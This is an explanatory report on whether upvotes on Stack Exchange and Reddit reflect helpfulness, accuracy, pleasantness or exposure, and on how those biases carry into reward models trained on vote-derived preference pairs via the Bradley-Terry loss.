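# Do forum votes track helpfulness or accuracy? What the answer means for reward models trained on them

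## How forum votes work and how a reward model learns from them

On question-and-answer forums such as Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora, readers vote on other people's answers. Since 2021, developers of language models (the programs behind chatbots) have used those votes as training data. They take two answers to the same question and label the one with more votes as better. They then train a separate model, called a reward model (or, in some papers, a preference model), on many such pairs until it can give any answer a single score for how good it is. Developers use these scores to train a chatbot. How well this works depends on what the votes measure, which depends partly on the forum's voting rules.

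### Voting on Stack Exchange

Stack Exchange is a network of sites, each devoted to one subject, where people post questions and answers. The company that runs it is named after the network's best-known site, Stack Overflow, which is for programmers. Every question and answer has an up arrow, a down arrow and a score beside it, and the score is upvotes minus downvotes. *Vote Early, Vote Often* (2010), a post on the company's blog, explained why these are so prominent: good content should rise to the top, "wrong or incorrect content" should sink to the bottom, and people who keep contributing useful material should gain privileges. The company thus had both usefulness and correctness in mind, but it gave voters a single pair of arrows for both.

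Voting is one of the privileges that users earn through reputation, a running total of points that grows when other people upvote their posts. Historically, users needed 15 points to upvote and 125 to downvote (Stack Overflow, 2025). In the same announcement, from November 2025, the company opened voting to everyone through "free votes", which newcomers can use before they have earned the points. Older datasets therefore mostly contain votes from people who already had some reputation on the site, though they had not always earned it by posting about the site's subject. According to a Stack Overflow help page, a user with 200 points on any one site in the network starts with a bonus of 100 on every other site, which is enough to upvote immediately on an unfamiliar subject but not to downvote.

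Downvoting an answer also takes one point from the voter and two from the answer's author, whereas upvoting takes none from the voter. Because of this penalty and the higher threshold for downvoting, Stack Exchange scores probably lean upwards, with mild disapproval mostly going unrecorded.

The page shows a second signal, a coloured tick that marks the accepted answer. Only the person who asked the question can give it, and only to one answer at a time. Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?* explains that the tick means the answer worked for the asker personally, not that it is the final verdict on the question. Some askers never come back to accept an answer, and others don't move the tick when a better answer arrives. The tick therefore records the judgement of one person who had the need but presumably lacked the knowledge, while the score adds up the judgements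 of many people who may have had neither or both.

For years the sites also pinned the accepted answer to the top of the list. Stack Overflow stopped doing this in 2021 and made the default order strictly by score, as its staff explained in *Unpinning the accepted answer from the top of the list of answers*. Other sites in the network could choose whether to do the same. Ask Ubuntu did, but Arqade, the video-game site, kept the accepted answer pinned. When the company reworked its sorting menu in 2022, a staff member noted in the *Timeline for Changes to answer sorting menu* that "Highest score" would be the first choice. A Stack Overflow reader who keeps the default settings therefore sees the highest-scored answer first, with its score beside it, before deciding whether to vote.

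### Voting on Reddit

Reddit has a looser structure, with many thousands of communities, called subreddits, in which registered users post links, stories and questions. Answers to a question appear as comments beneath it. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015) describes a voting system in which any registered user can vote up or down. Reddit has no site-wide equivalent of the accepted-answer mark.

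Reddit ranks posts and comments differently. *What Is Reddit?*, an introduction to the site, explains that a post's position depends on its score and age. If two posts both have a score of 8, one from half an hour ago ranks above one from an hour ago. Age does not count against comments in the same way. The highest-scoring comments appear first by default, but readers can choose another order, such as newest first or "controversial", which favours comments with many upvotes and many downvotes.

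Reddit usually shows scores too, but a subreddit can hide the scores of comments for a chosen number of minutes, according to the technology site ITGeared. Reddit used to deliberately obscure the separate counts of upvotes and downvotes as a defence against spam, though it said the difference between them was accurate. In July 2014 it removed the separate counts from the site. A dataset built from scores alone therefore can't distinguish a comment with 3 upvotes and no downvotes from one with 103 upvotes and 100 downvotes, even though voters were almost evenly divided on the second.

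### How few visitors vote

Glenski and colleagues estimated that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view. Their data did not show this directly, so the figure is good for an order of magnitude at most. They also checked about 93,000 posts four days after sampling them. Half had a final score of 2 or less, while a few scored in the thousands. These were top-level posts rather than answers, but one or two people probably decide the score of a typical answer too.

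Turnout on Stack Exchange is harder to estimate. Willison (2019), in *28th March 2019*, an entry on his link blog, quoted the company's figures of over 100 million monthly visitors and over 125,000 people who write answers each month, or about one answer writer for every 800 visitors. He said he would love to know how many people upvote. The majority who don't vote may differ from those who do. jlericson (2023), in *If more users could vote, would they engage more?*, looked at feedback from readers who lacked the reputation to vote and found that people who arrived through Google were much less inclined to choose the up arrow. A score therefore comes from a small, self-selected group, which may distort it.

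### From votes to preference pairs

A computer can check a language model's work on some tasks, such as arithmetic or code that comes with tests, but not on most questions that people ask. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models from human feedback, Lambert calls preferences "what we reach for when there is no right answer". He adds that comparisons are convenient to collect because people can often say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves.

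A preference pair records one such comparison. It consists of a question, two answers to it, and a label marking one answer as better. For *WorldPM*, a project of Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) made pairs from forum data by taking a question, randomly picking two answers with different scores, and labeling the higher-scoring one "chosen" and the other "rejected".

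Suppose a question about sorting a list has one answer with a score of 12 and another with a score of 3. The first becomes the chosen answer and the second the rejected one. The basic version of the method records only which answer scored higher, so scores of 500 and 3 would produce the same label. Because both answers belong to the same question, neither gains an advantage from a more popular question drawing more visitors. But the method doesn't correct for differences in how many people saw each answer within that question.

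Pairs multiply quickly. Two answers with different scores make one pair, but five answers with five different scores make ten.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model, whose last layer normally predicts the next word. In the standard method, as Wang and colleagues describe it, developers replace that layer with one that produces a single number, the reward, after the model has processed the question and the answer. The number is meaningless until the model is trained, which relies on an assumption that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 in work on paired comparisons.

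They assumed that every competitor has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of answers A and B, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%. As A's lead grows, the probability climbs towards 100% without reaching it. The probability depends only on the gap between the rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would leave all the predictions unchanged, and a reward of 4 has no meaning by itself.

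Training then needs a measure of how wrong a prediction was, which is the loss. For one pair, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual label:

$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{worse}} - r_{\text{better}}}\right)$$

Here the label determines which answer is "better" and which is "worse". Suppose the reward model gives the answer with 12 points a reward of 2 and the answer with 3 points a reward of 1. The gap of 1 gives a predicted chance of 73% that the 12-point answer is the better one, and a loss of about 0.31. If the rewards were swapped, the predicted chance would be 27% and the loss about 1.31.

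| Reward of the labelled winner minus reward of the loser | Predicted chance of the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 |

After each batch of pairs, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal settings to lower the average loss, which in practice raises the rewards of labelled winners relative to those of the losers. The push is strongest where the model was most wrong, because its size is one minus the probability the model gave to the label. That is 0.27 at a gap of 1 and 0.73 at a gap of −1.

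The trained reward is a prediction about labels. Suppose many pairs look alike to the model, each with a tidy answer that includes an example and a bare one-line answer, and the tidy answer is labelled "better" in 73% of them. The average loss is lowest when the predicted chance equals this frequency, which happens at a reward gap of about 1. A larger gap would raise the loss on the other 27% of pairs by more in total than it lowered the loss on the 73%, and a smaller gap would do the reverse. In general, the best gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of such pairs in which the first answer is labelled the winner. If the labels came from votes, a high reward means that the answer resembles answers that, for whatever reason, out-scored the ones they were compared with.

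Lambert has a broader complaint, which applies to paid comparisons as much as to votes. A reward model reduces helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste to one number, along with any influence from how the comparison was framed. People can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of three numbers can reproduce that. The vote scores of answers to a single question can't form such a cycle, because they are already numbers. That makes forum labels easier to fit but no more accurate, since each reader already had to reduce all those considerations to an upvote or a downvote.

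Developers then use the reward model in one of two ways to steer the answers of a language model, called the policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, while a penalty keeps the policy close to its original version. In best-of-n sampling, the policy stays unchanged and writes n answers to the same question, and the user gets the one with the highest reward.

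### Why developers turned to forum votes

Lambert says a typical contract with a data vendor for paid comparisons costs about $500,000, and that much of the first batches is thrown away while the developer and vendor work out what they want. A developer doesn't have to pay people to vote on forums, because users cast those votes years ago for their own reasons. Forums also cover subjects for which a vendor would struggle to find annotators.

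*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced forum votes into the training of preference models. The researchers looked for large public sources partly because they expected high-quality human data to be expensive. They planned to train on the votes first, then on a smaller set of more specific comparisons. Wang and colleagues later gathered about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange alone. They then continued training on annotated datasets of roughly 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 examples, so the forum supplied nearly 20 times as many comparisons as the largest of these and over 2,000 times as many as the smallest.

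Such a large set of labels is attractive even if the labels are rough, provided that the errors are random. Random errors mostly shrink the gaps between rewards without changing their order. If the errors are systematic, more data only teaches the model to reproduce them more faithfully. Askell and colleagues gave "the popularity of a StackExchange answer, or the quality of a paragraph summary" as examples of what they meant by ranked preferences. Popularity and quality are different things, but the loss treats every label derived from votes as if it meant that one answer is better than another. Whether it does is an open question. An answer may score higher because readers found it more helpful, because it was correct where the other was wrong, because readers simply enjoyed it more, or because more of them saw it. The label and the loss would be the same in each case.

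## Popularity, helpfulness, accuracy and pleasantness are different things

An answer's popularity is its score, which is shown on the page. The other three are harder to measure. Helpfulness is how well an answer meets the need of the person who asked, or of a later reader with the same need, so those are the people to ask. Accuracy is whether the answer's claims are true, or its code or advice works, whatever readers think. A test or an expert can sometimes settle this. Pleasantness is how much readers enjoy an answer or agree with it, regardless of whether it is useful or true.

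These four qualities often occur together. A clear and correct explanation is usually useful and pleasant to read, and it may well collect votes. But a post can also have one of these qualities and lack another, and there are real examples for every pair.

### A popular answer with a bug

In 2010 someone asked on Stack Overflow how to make a Java program display a number of bytes such as 123,456,789 as "123.5 MB". Andreas Lundblad posted a few lines of code that used logarithms to find the right unit, instead of trying each unit in turn as an earlier answer had. Eight years later his answer had over a thousand upvotes and hundreds of thousands of views. Sebastian Baltes compared Java code from Stack Overflow with public projects on GitHub and found that this was the most copied snippet. *The most copied StackOverflow snippet of all time is flawed!* (Lundblad, 2019) explains what was wrong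 with it.

The code chooses the unit before it rounds the number. Given 999,999 bytes, it chooses kilobytes because the number is below a million, then rounds 999.999 to one decimal place and prints "1000.0 kB" instead of "1.0 MB". The error starts at 999,950 bytes and recurs just below each larger unit. If file sizes were spread evenly between one kilobyte and one megabyte, about one in 20,000 would trigger it.

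So the answer was popular and inaccurate, but probably also helpful, since most of the programmers who copied it needed a readable file size and nearly always got one.

Lundblad checked all 22 answers on the page and found the same bug, or a variation of it, in every one, so voters had no correct answer to choose. Any preference pair made from that page would label one flawed answer as better than another. That label could still be right about helpfulness, since one flawed answer may be much easier to use than another, but a high score on that page was no evidence that the code was correct.

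An answer can also be accurate without giving the asker much of what they wanted. History News Network described a question on the history subreddit r/AskHistorians about why medieval artists so often painted people fighting large snails. The reply began "We don't know. Seriously", and added that there are as many explanations as scholars. A confident, made-up answer might have satisfied more readers. The question had over 5,000 upvotes, but these show only that people liked the question.

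### Why r/AskHistorians overrules votes

The founder of r/AskHistorians started it in 2011 and preferred hands-off moderation. *Towards Intersectional Moderation* (Gilbert, 2023) reports that as the subreddit grew, its members saw upvotes go to Holocaust denial and to the Lost Cause, a myth that glorifies the Confederacy in the American Civil War. The moderators, many of them experts in some area of history, responded with strict rules. They now delete answers that are speculative, bigoted or too thin, regardless of score.

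Gilbert (2020) interviewed moderators and other members of a history subreddit for *I run the world's largest historical outreach project*. The moderators distrusted scores because most voters lack the expertise to judge an answer, because votes reflect what voters already believe, and because early comments get more votes regardless of quality. In this report's terms, they thought votes reflected pleasantness and exposure more than accuracy. Readers seem to accept this view. In a 2016 census of the subreddit, only 20% of the 3,893 respondents had a history degree or were studying for one, and 91.6% thought the moderation was about right. The respondents were presumably regulars, so casual visitors who also vote may feel differently.

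Moderators delete comments for reasons other than inaccuracy. In one very popular thread, only 39 of 723 comments survived. When a moderator went through the thread at 594 comments, he counted 534 that were just asking or complaining about the deletions. Moderators also remove answers they consider sound. Reddit user LillyPip shared an exchange in which a moderator called one of LillyPip's answers "solid" but said it needed more work to explain the subject in depth. The moderators had approved it and then changed their minds. So their standard includes thoroughness as well as accuracy, and a short correct answer can fail it.

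The thread with 723 comments also shows that askers and bystanders can want different things. The asker wanted to know the context of some old photographs of a sex show put on for soldiers. A moderator guessed that the soldiers were Americans in Korea and described what historians knew about similar entertainment in Japan. The asker thanked him. Another reader then asked whether the uniforms could reveal the location. The moderator said he had little desire to investigate further because the women had probably performed under some duress. Several readers insulted him for this, and one told him to keep his feelings out of history. The answer had apparently helped the asker, but some other readers found it unwelcome. This evidence comes from written replies, though, and angry readers may be more likely to write than contented ones.

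That answer is a poor example of an accurate but unpleasant one, because part of it was guesswork. Statements that the Holocaust happened are a better example. One moderator told Gilbert that many of the team, especially those who comment on subjects such as Holocaust denial, had received insulting private messages. Their statements were true, and the people who sent the messages plainly did not want to read them.

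Popularity can differ from pleasantness even for pictures, which offer a fairly clean test because a viewer has little to judge except whether the picture is appealing. Glenski and colleagues built an online game, GuessTheKarma, to collect people's preferences between pictures without the influence of votes or rankings. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) reports that Reddit scores did not predict those preferences very well across the game's 400 pairs.

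### How exposure enters the score

A score can drift away from what people like because it is a total, and totals depend on how many people were there to vote:

$$\text{expected score} = \text{exposure} \times (\text{chance a viewer upvotes} - \text{chance a viewer downvotes})$$

The difference in brackets is the net chance of an upvote. Suppose two answers to the same question have these figures:

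| | Exposure | Upvote chance | Downvote chance | Net chance | Expected score | Expected score with 1,000 viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1,000 | 3% | 1% | 2% | 20 | 20 |
| Answer B | 200 | 7% | 1% | 6% | 12 | 60 |

Viewers are three times as favourable to B as to A, but A has the higher expected score because five times as many people saw it. B would need about 334 viewers to overtake A. A preference pair made from the expected scores would label A as better.

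Real scores also vary by luck. If every viewer decided independently, B would outscore A about one time in eight because a few more of its viewers happened to vote. Luck matters far more when the answers have scores of 2 and 1.

Dennis McClendon, an r/AskHistorians contributor, described a real case of this problem to Gilbert. He sometimes finds a question three or four hours late, when someone relying on half-remembered college reading has already posted a "C-" answer and received 30 or 40 upvotes. He then writes a better one, and "8 or 10 people see it". Even if all ten upvoted him, he would lose by at least 20 points. He was judging his own answer, and his numbers are impressions, but he would still lose if they were somewhat off. Stack Overflow users call the advantage of answering early the "Fastest Gun in the West" problem. Lundblad mentions it too, although his own answer overcame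 it.

His snippet also shows how little one can learn about viewers' reactions from a large score. It received a thousand or so upvotes from hundreds of thousands of views, so fewer than about one view in a hundred led to an upvote. Most of the viewers who didn't vote may have been delighted with the code, or may have left without using it.

Dividing an answer's score by the number of people who read it would correct for exposure, but Stack Exchange counts views of the whole page and doesn't record how many readers reached each answer. Even with an exact count, the score per reader would still contain some popularity bias, because experiments have shown that earlier votes and an answer's position affect how people vote.

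### From a higher score to a true answer

Someone who trains a reward model on votes and expects it to favour true answers is relying on three premises, usually without stating them:

1. If one answer has a higher score than another, readers preferred it.
2. The answer that readers prefer is the one that helps.
3. The answer that helps is the accurate one.

If each of the three premises held for 90% of pairs, and the exceptions were unrelated, all three would hold for only 73%. Some of the labels on the remaining pairs would still be correct by chance.

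A developer who only wants helpful answers doesn't need the last premise. Stanford's Human Preferences Dataset, for example, contains 385,000 comparisons between Reddit comments, which are "meant to reflect the helpfulness of one response over another", according to its description. But its 18 subject areas range from cooking to legal advice. A legal answer that is wrong about the law will rarely help anyone for long, so in some of these areas a claim about helpfulness is partly a claim about accuracy.

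A higher score means that readers preferred one answer to another only if similar numbers of people saw both, enough of them voted to outweigh luck, and they were voting on the text. Unequal exposure and herding are the best-known ways these conditions fail, but some people also vote for reasons unrelated to the answer. A user of Server Fault, the Stack Exchange site for system administrators, explained one such reason in a 2016 comment preserved in *Timeline for Voted Down on Answer*. The site automatically deletes some poor questions, but a positive score on an answer can save them. He therefore considered an answer "not useful" if it was keeping a bad question from being deleted, so he might downvote a good answer. Nobody knows how common this kind of voting is.

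People may also vote on posts they haven't read. Dev and colleagues cite a finding that most Reddit users don't read the articles they vote on. The problem is probably smaller for answers, because opening an article on another site takes more effort than reading a comment already on the screen.

**What readers prefer is what helps.** This assumption holds only if voters share the asker's need or judge the answer on the asker's behalf. The asker has at most one vote on each answer, so an answer with a score of 20 has at least 19 upvotes from other people. Some of them had the same problem, but others were browsing and may have upvoted the answer for being funny, clever or in line with their own opinions. One r/AskHistorians reader told Gilbert that he liked the subreddit because he didn't have to search through puns about Alexander the Great, which might get the most votes on a subreddit with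 looser rules.

Many people who need an answer never vote. When Stack Overflow tracked copying from its pages for two weeks in spring 2021, 86% of the copies came from anonymous users. These visitors had found something they wanted to use, so they were well placed to judge whether an answer was helpful, but the site did not let them vote.

The accepted-answer tick is also an imperfect measure, even though it comes from the asker. Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016), in *The Myopia of Crowds*, compared acceptance with voting across 250 Stack Exchange communities and found that askers appeared to rely even more than voters on shortcuts, such as an answer's position on the page and how much of the screen it filled. Voters were also more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, so votes partly reflect the asker's judgement.

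It is safest to treat helpfulness as a sign of accuracy when readers try an answer and see whether it works before they vote. A cake that doesn't rise is good evidence against a recipe, but a reader who enjoys a false story about the Middle Ages may never find out that it is false. The byte-count snippet falls between these cases, because programmers could test it but were unlikely to notice the bug. Even a conscientious tester who tried ten file sizes at random would have had only about a one in 2,000 chance of hitting it.

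### Condorcet's jury theorem

A defender of votes could argue that a crowd corrects the mistakes of individual readers. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave this idea a precise form in 1785. Suppose a group chooses between two options, one of them correct, by majority vote. Each voter has the same chance of being right, and the votes are independent, meaning that whether one voter is right doesn't change the chance that another is. Condorcet proved that if each voter's chance is above 50%, a larger group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows.

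For a forum, imagine that every voter picks one of two answers and that only one of the answers is accurate:

| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 65% | 43% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |

If 101 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. This is the best argument for trusting votes on accuracy, because it doesn't require the voters to be experts. But it does require many votes. If only one or two people decide the score of a typical answer, combining votes adds little or no accuracy to most preference pairs.

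The last column is more worrying, because when voters are right 45% of the time, each additional voter makes a correct majority less likely. Voters do this badly when something, such as a popular myth, pulls them towards the wrong answer. If they simply knew nothing and guessed at random, they would be right half the time. The people who upvoted the Holocaust denial that r/AskHistorians members saw may have been pulled in this way, and more voters like them would not have helped.

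Independence is harder to defend. If one person is right 60% of the time and 100 others copy that person's vote, the majority is also right 60% of the time. Hiding the scores would prevent this copying but would not make the votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, concepts or circumstances. For example, programmers who test the same snippet on ordinary file sizes will all conclude that it works, even if it fails on unusual ones.

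Suppose 80% of questions are straightforward, and each voter is right about them 70% of the time. The other 20% involve a common misconception, and each voter is right about those only 20% of the time. Averaged over all questions, a voter is still right 60% of the time, as in the middle column of the table. But the majority of 101 voters will now almost always be right on the straightforward questions and wrong on the misleading ones. It is therefore right about 80% of the time instead of 98%, and would do no better with a million voters.

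This example shows why Condorcet's two conditions are difficult to satisfy together. Votes look independent only when we condition on everything the voters have in common, including any misconception. But given a shared misconception, the voters are no longer right more than half the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), who call voter independence "notoriously violated", proved a more modest theorem under weaker assumptions, in which large crowds do better than small groups but remain fallible. The crowd in the example is likewise right more often than a single voter (80% against 60%).

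Nearly all of the crowd's remaining mistakes come from the shared misconception, so they would be systematic errors in a reward model's training labels.

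## How visibility and earlier votes distort scores

Readers' shared misconceptions can distort scores, but so can factors unrelated to an answer's text. Readers can see earlier votes, and they see some answers before others or never scroll to the rest.

These effects are hard to measure from ordinary voting records. An answer with ten upvotes today will probably gain more tomorrow, but it might do so even if nobody could see the score, because tomorrow's readers will like a good answer as much as today's did. The cleanest solution is to add a vote to randomly chosen answers and track the votes that follow.

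### What a planted vote does

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran an experiment on a social news site where people comment on stories and vote on the comments. They randomly gave some new comments an upvote and others a downvote, and left the rest alone. Because the assignment was random, the groups were equally good on average, so any later difference between them had to come from the planted vote.

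A planted upvote made later readers 32% more likely to upvote the comment. If 50 readers in 1,000 would normally have upvoted it, about 66 would do so after the planted vote. Each extra upvote could influence the next reader, and final ratings were 25% higher on average.

Planted downvotes had no such lasting effect. In the blog post *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor explained that some readers joined in while others corrected the vote, and over time the two reactions cancelled out. Amazon shoppers seem to make similar corrections. Dev and colleagues cite a study that found product reviews there attract more votes when they are ranked too high or too low.

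A planted upvote could raise a comment's score by changing readers' opinions or by getting more of them to vote, since most votes on the site were upvotes. The researchers could partly separate the two because they observed the same users many times. According to Taylor, the planted votes drew more people into voting, but there was little evidence that they drew in a different type of person. The share of upvotes also changed within groups of similar users, so he concluded that changed opinion was a significant part of the effect. Both the changed opinions and the extra votes distort the score as a measure of quality, because a random vote contains no information about the comment.

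The size of the effect depended on the topic and on whether readers were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies, so the 25% figure would not apply to every forum.

### Why downvotes lasted on Reddit

Glenski and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014 but got a different result for downvotes. Every two minutes, their program picked the newest post and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing, sometimes after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later they recorded the post's score and subtracted the program's vote. Posts the program upvoted scored 11% higher on average than posts it left alone, and posts it downvoted scored 5% lower. The length of the delay made little difference.

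These averages are unreliable because a few Reddit posts get enormous scores. The differences between the averages became statistically significant when the researchers excluded the top 1% of posts, although other tests on the full data also found differences. An upvote left the median score at 2 but made a score of at least 2,000 about 25% more likely. A downvote lowered the median from 2 to 1 but did not make very high scores rarer.

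The researchers said it was unclear why the experiments disagreed about downvotes, but they listed several differences between them. The earlier experiment used comments instead of posts, always planted its votes immediately, and took place on a site with friendships between users. That site also ordered comments only by time, whereas Reddit's ranking depends on scores.

Ranking is probably the best explanation for why downvotes hurt the median post but not posts that found a large audience. On a page sorted by time, a downvoted comment stays where it is, so just as many people see it, and anyone who finds the downvote unfair can cancel it with an upvote. On Reddit, a downvote also moves the post down the list, where people who would have upvoted it may never see it.

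One vote can move a new post a long way. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, gives the formula that Reddit used to rank posts within a subreddit:

$$\text{ranking value} = \log(\text{upvotes} - \text{downvotes}) - \frac{\text{age in minutes}}{750}$$

If the logarithm is to base 10, going from a score of 1 to 2 helps a post as much as being nearly four hours newer, while going from 100 to 101 helps only as much as being about three minutes newer.

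But ranking explains the effect of upvotes less well. A planted upvote on Reddit could both impress readers and bring in more of them, so it should have had a larger effect than on the site that sorted by time. It added only 11%, compared with 25% on the other site. Perhaps people pay more attention to scores when they read comments than when they read posts, or perhaps many Reddit posts drop out of view before a second person sees them, regardless of the first vote. To find out, someone would have to run the same experiment on one site with score-based ranking switched on and off.

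Forum answers fall between the two cases. Forums usually sort them by score, as Reddit does with posts, but readers can reach the lowest of three answers with a short scroll. On Stack Exchange, where voters lose a point for downvoting an answer, upward herding is probably the bigger problem.

In a more recent experiment on Stack Overflow itself, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026, *Good Question!*) gave random upvotes to new questions in 2022 and analysed 22,856 of them. An upvote made a question more visible and more likely to receive an answer. The researchers wanted to know whether encouragement keeps people on the site (it does), so they measured what the asker did next, not how other people voted. Questions without a planted vote disappeared from the sample more often than questions with two planted upvotes (32.8% against 28.5%). Most of the losses were deletions. An early vote may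 therefore affect whether a page survives long enough to become training data.

### Position on the page

The clearest example of position bias comes from Hacker News, a site for sharing technology links whose main ranking shows 30 stories per page. Stoddard looked at stories that entered this ranking with exactly 3 upvotes within half an hour of submission. They had done equally well so far, so whether they landed on the first page depended mostly on how strong the other stories were at that moment. Stories that started on the first page finished with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

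That is a sevenfold difference between stories with the same early record. The effect is probably smaller for forum answers, because few Hacker News readers open the second page, whereas readers of an answer page can reach the bottom without clicking.

The largest body of evidence on answers comes from Burghardt and colleagues, who analysed votes on 250 Stack Exchange communities up to September 2014. They recorded each answer's features just before a vote was cast, then used logistic regression to estimate how strongly each feature was associated with getting the vote. The two strongest predictors were the answer's position on the page and its share of the total word count of all answers to the question. The author's reputation, the number of links and the readability of the text were only weakly associated with it.

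As the number of answers grew from 2 to 20, both features became more important and voters became easier to predict. Many voters seem to cope with a long page by choosing from the answers that are easiest to notice. If they were reading every answer carefully, a longer list should make their choices harder to predict.

The result for length supports the same conclusion. An answer's share of the words on the page mattered much more than its word count, which had a slightly negative association with votes. A 200-word answer stands out among 50-word answers but not among 400-word ones. Still, the longest answer on a page may also be the most thorough, so it may deserve some of these votes.

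Acceptance also had more influence on crowded pages, where an answer's appeal to voters usually rose more after it got the tick. The tick may not have caused all of that rise, because the sites still pinned accepted answers to the top in those years. Unless the measure of page order accounted for the pinning, some of the tick's apparent effect is position bias.

The main weakness of this study is that it did not assign answer positions at random. The top answer is usually there because earlier voters liked it, perhaps for good reason. Burghardt and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate voters' use of shortcuts from their response to quality. Their best evidence for shortcuts is that position matters more as the number of answers grows. It is not obvious why this would happen if position were only a sign of quality. But they also suggest that people who vote late, when there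 are already many answers, may be lazier, which could explain the trend.

About 10% of the questions in their data had no answer and 42% had only one, so more than half had nothing to rank. But questions with many answers have a disproportionate influence on a reward model because they supply far more preference pairs, and voters seem to rely most on position when judging those answers.

### Separating early votes from quality

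To get closer to cause and effect without an experiment, Dev and colleagues used instrumental variables, a method from economics. Economists have used it to study whether going to college raises people's pay. Simply comparing graduates with everyone else is misleading, because able people are more likely to go to college and would have earned more anyway. But growing up near a college also makes people more likely to attend, so economists can use distance from a college as an "instrument". If distance affects pay in no other way, any difference in pay between people who grew up near a college and people who didn't must come from college itself.

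Good forum answers attract both early and late votes, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that early votes cause later ones. The researchers therefore used an answer's timing as their instrument, measured by how long after the question it arrived and whether it came first, second or later. An early answer has more time to collect the first votes and climb the page. The researchers assumed that timing affects later votes only in this way.

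The study covers about 1.9 million answers on three Stack Exchange sites, which are about the English language, mathematics and everyday computing (Super User). In the version of the analysis shown below, the early period ends when the answers to a question have received 5% of their eventual total votes. The numbers are the estimated effects on later votes.

| Site | Early votes, ordinary regression | Early votes, with instrument | Position, ordinary regression | Position, with instrument |
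|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Super User | 1.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

An ordinary regression makes early votes look about twice as influential as they are, because its estimate also includes the effect of quality. Taken at face value, the corrected estimate means that about half of the link between early and later votes on these sites came from the influence of the early votes, and the other half from lasting differences between the answers.

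It is risky to read more than that into the size of the numbers, because the researchers converted votes to logarithms in another part of the study and don't make clear whether they did so here. If they used plain votes, each extra early vote on the English site led to about 0.44 later ones, but if they used logarithms, the 0.44 would describe percentage changes.

A bigger problem with the position estimates is that their direction is unclear. The paper numbers positions from 1 at the top, so a positive effect would mean that answers lower on the page gained more votes. The researchers interpret it as an advantage for higher answers, so they may have reversed the numbering. If they didn't, the result could simply reflect that only popular questions have a tenth answer.

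The method also assumes that an answer's timing is unrelated to its quality, which nobody can test. Burghardt and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the first people to answer on Stack Overflow tend to have higher reputations. If they also write better answers, the method overstates the influence of early votes. Dev and colleagues tried to correct for this by controlling for the author's reputation, but reputation is only a rough guide to the quality of one answer.

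The two studies seem to disagree about herding. Burghardt and colleagues found that the existing score had little influence on voters, while Dev and colleagues found a large effect of early votes. This may be partly because the score determines the page order, so the two are correlated and a regression can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, argue that the instrumental-variable study can't separate herding from position bias either. The evidence that early luck has a lasting effect on scores is therefore stronger than the evidence about whether herding or page position causes it.

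Dev and colleagues used a second instrument, the popularity of the questions an author had previously answered, to study whether the author's standing wins votes. If two people are equally able but one happened to answer a question that later drew a crowd, she will have more points and more badges, the small awards that Stack Exchange displays beside a user's name. If her next answer also gets more votes, her standing may be the reason. Points mattered little, but gold badges, the rarest kind, had two to three times the effect of silver or bronze ones. This instrument is questionable too, because an excellent answer can itself bring readers to a question, so the popularity of past questions may reflect ability as well as luck.

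### Why early answers collect more votes

When most readers come and go quickly, as they do on Reddit, an early answer can gain a large lead from timing alone, even if every visitor reads every answer on the page. Suppose 1,000 people visit a thread in its first hour, and the number of new visitors halves every hour after that. About 2,000 people will visit, 1,750 of them in the first three hours. If two equally good answers each earn a net upvote from 2% of the people who see them, one posted at the start will reach a score of 40 and one posted three hours later will reach 5.

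On Stack Exchange, search engines can send readers to the same page for years, so a delay of a few hours directly reduces an answer's exposure very little. The median wait for a first answer in Burghardt and colleagues' data was under three hours. The early answer's advantage there must come mostly from collecting a few votes while it is the only answer, so that it is already at the top with a visible score when the next one arrives.

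Such a lead can sustain itself. If 90% of visitors read the top answer and 45% read the second, the second can catch up only if its readers are more than twice as likely to upvote it. A slightly better answer would therefore stay behind however long the page exists.

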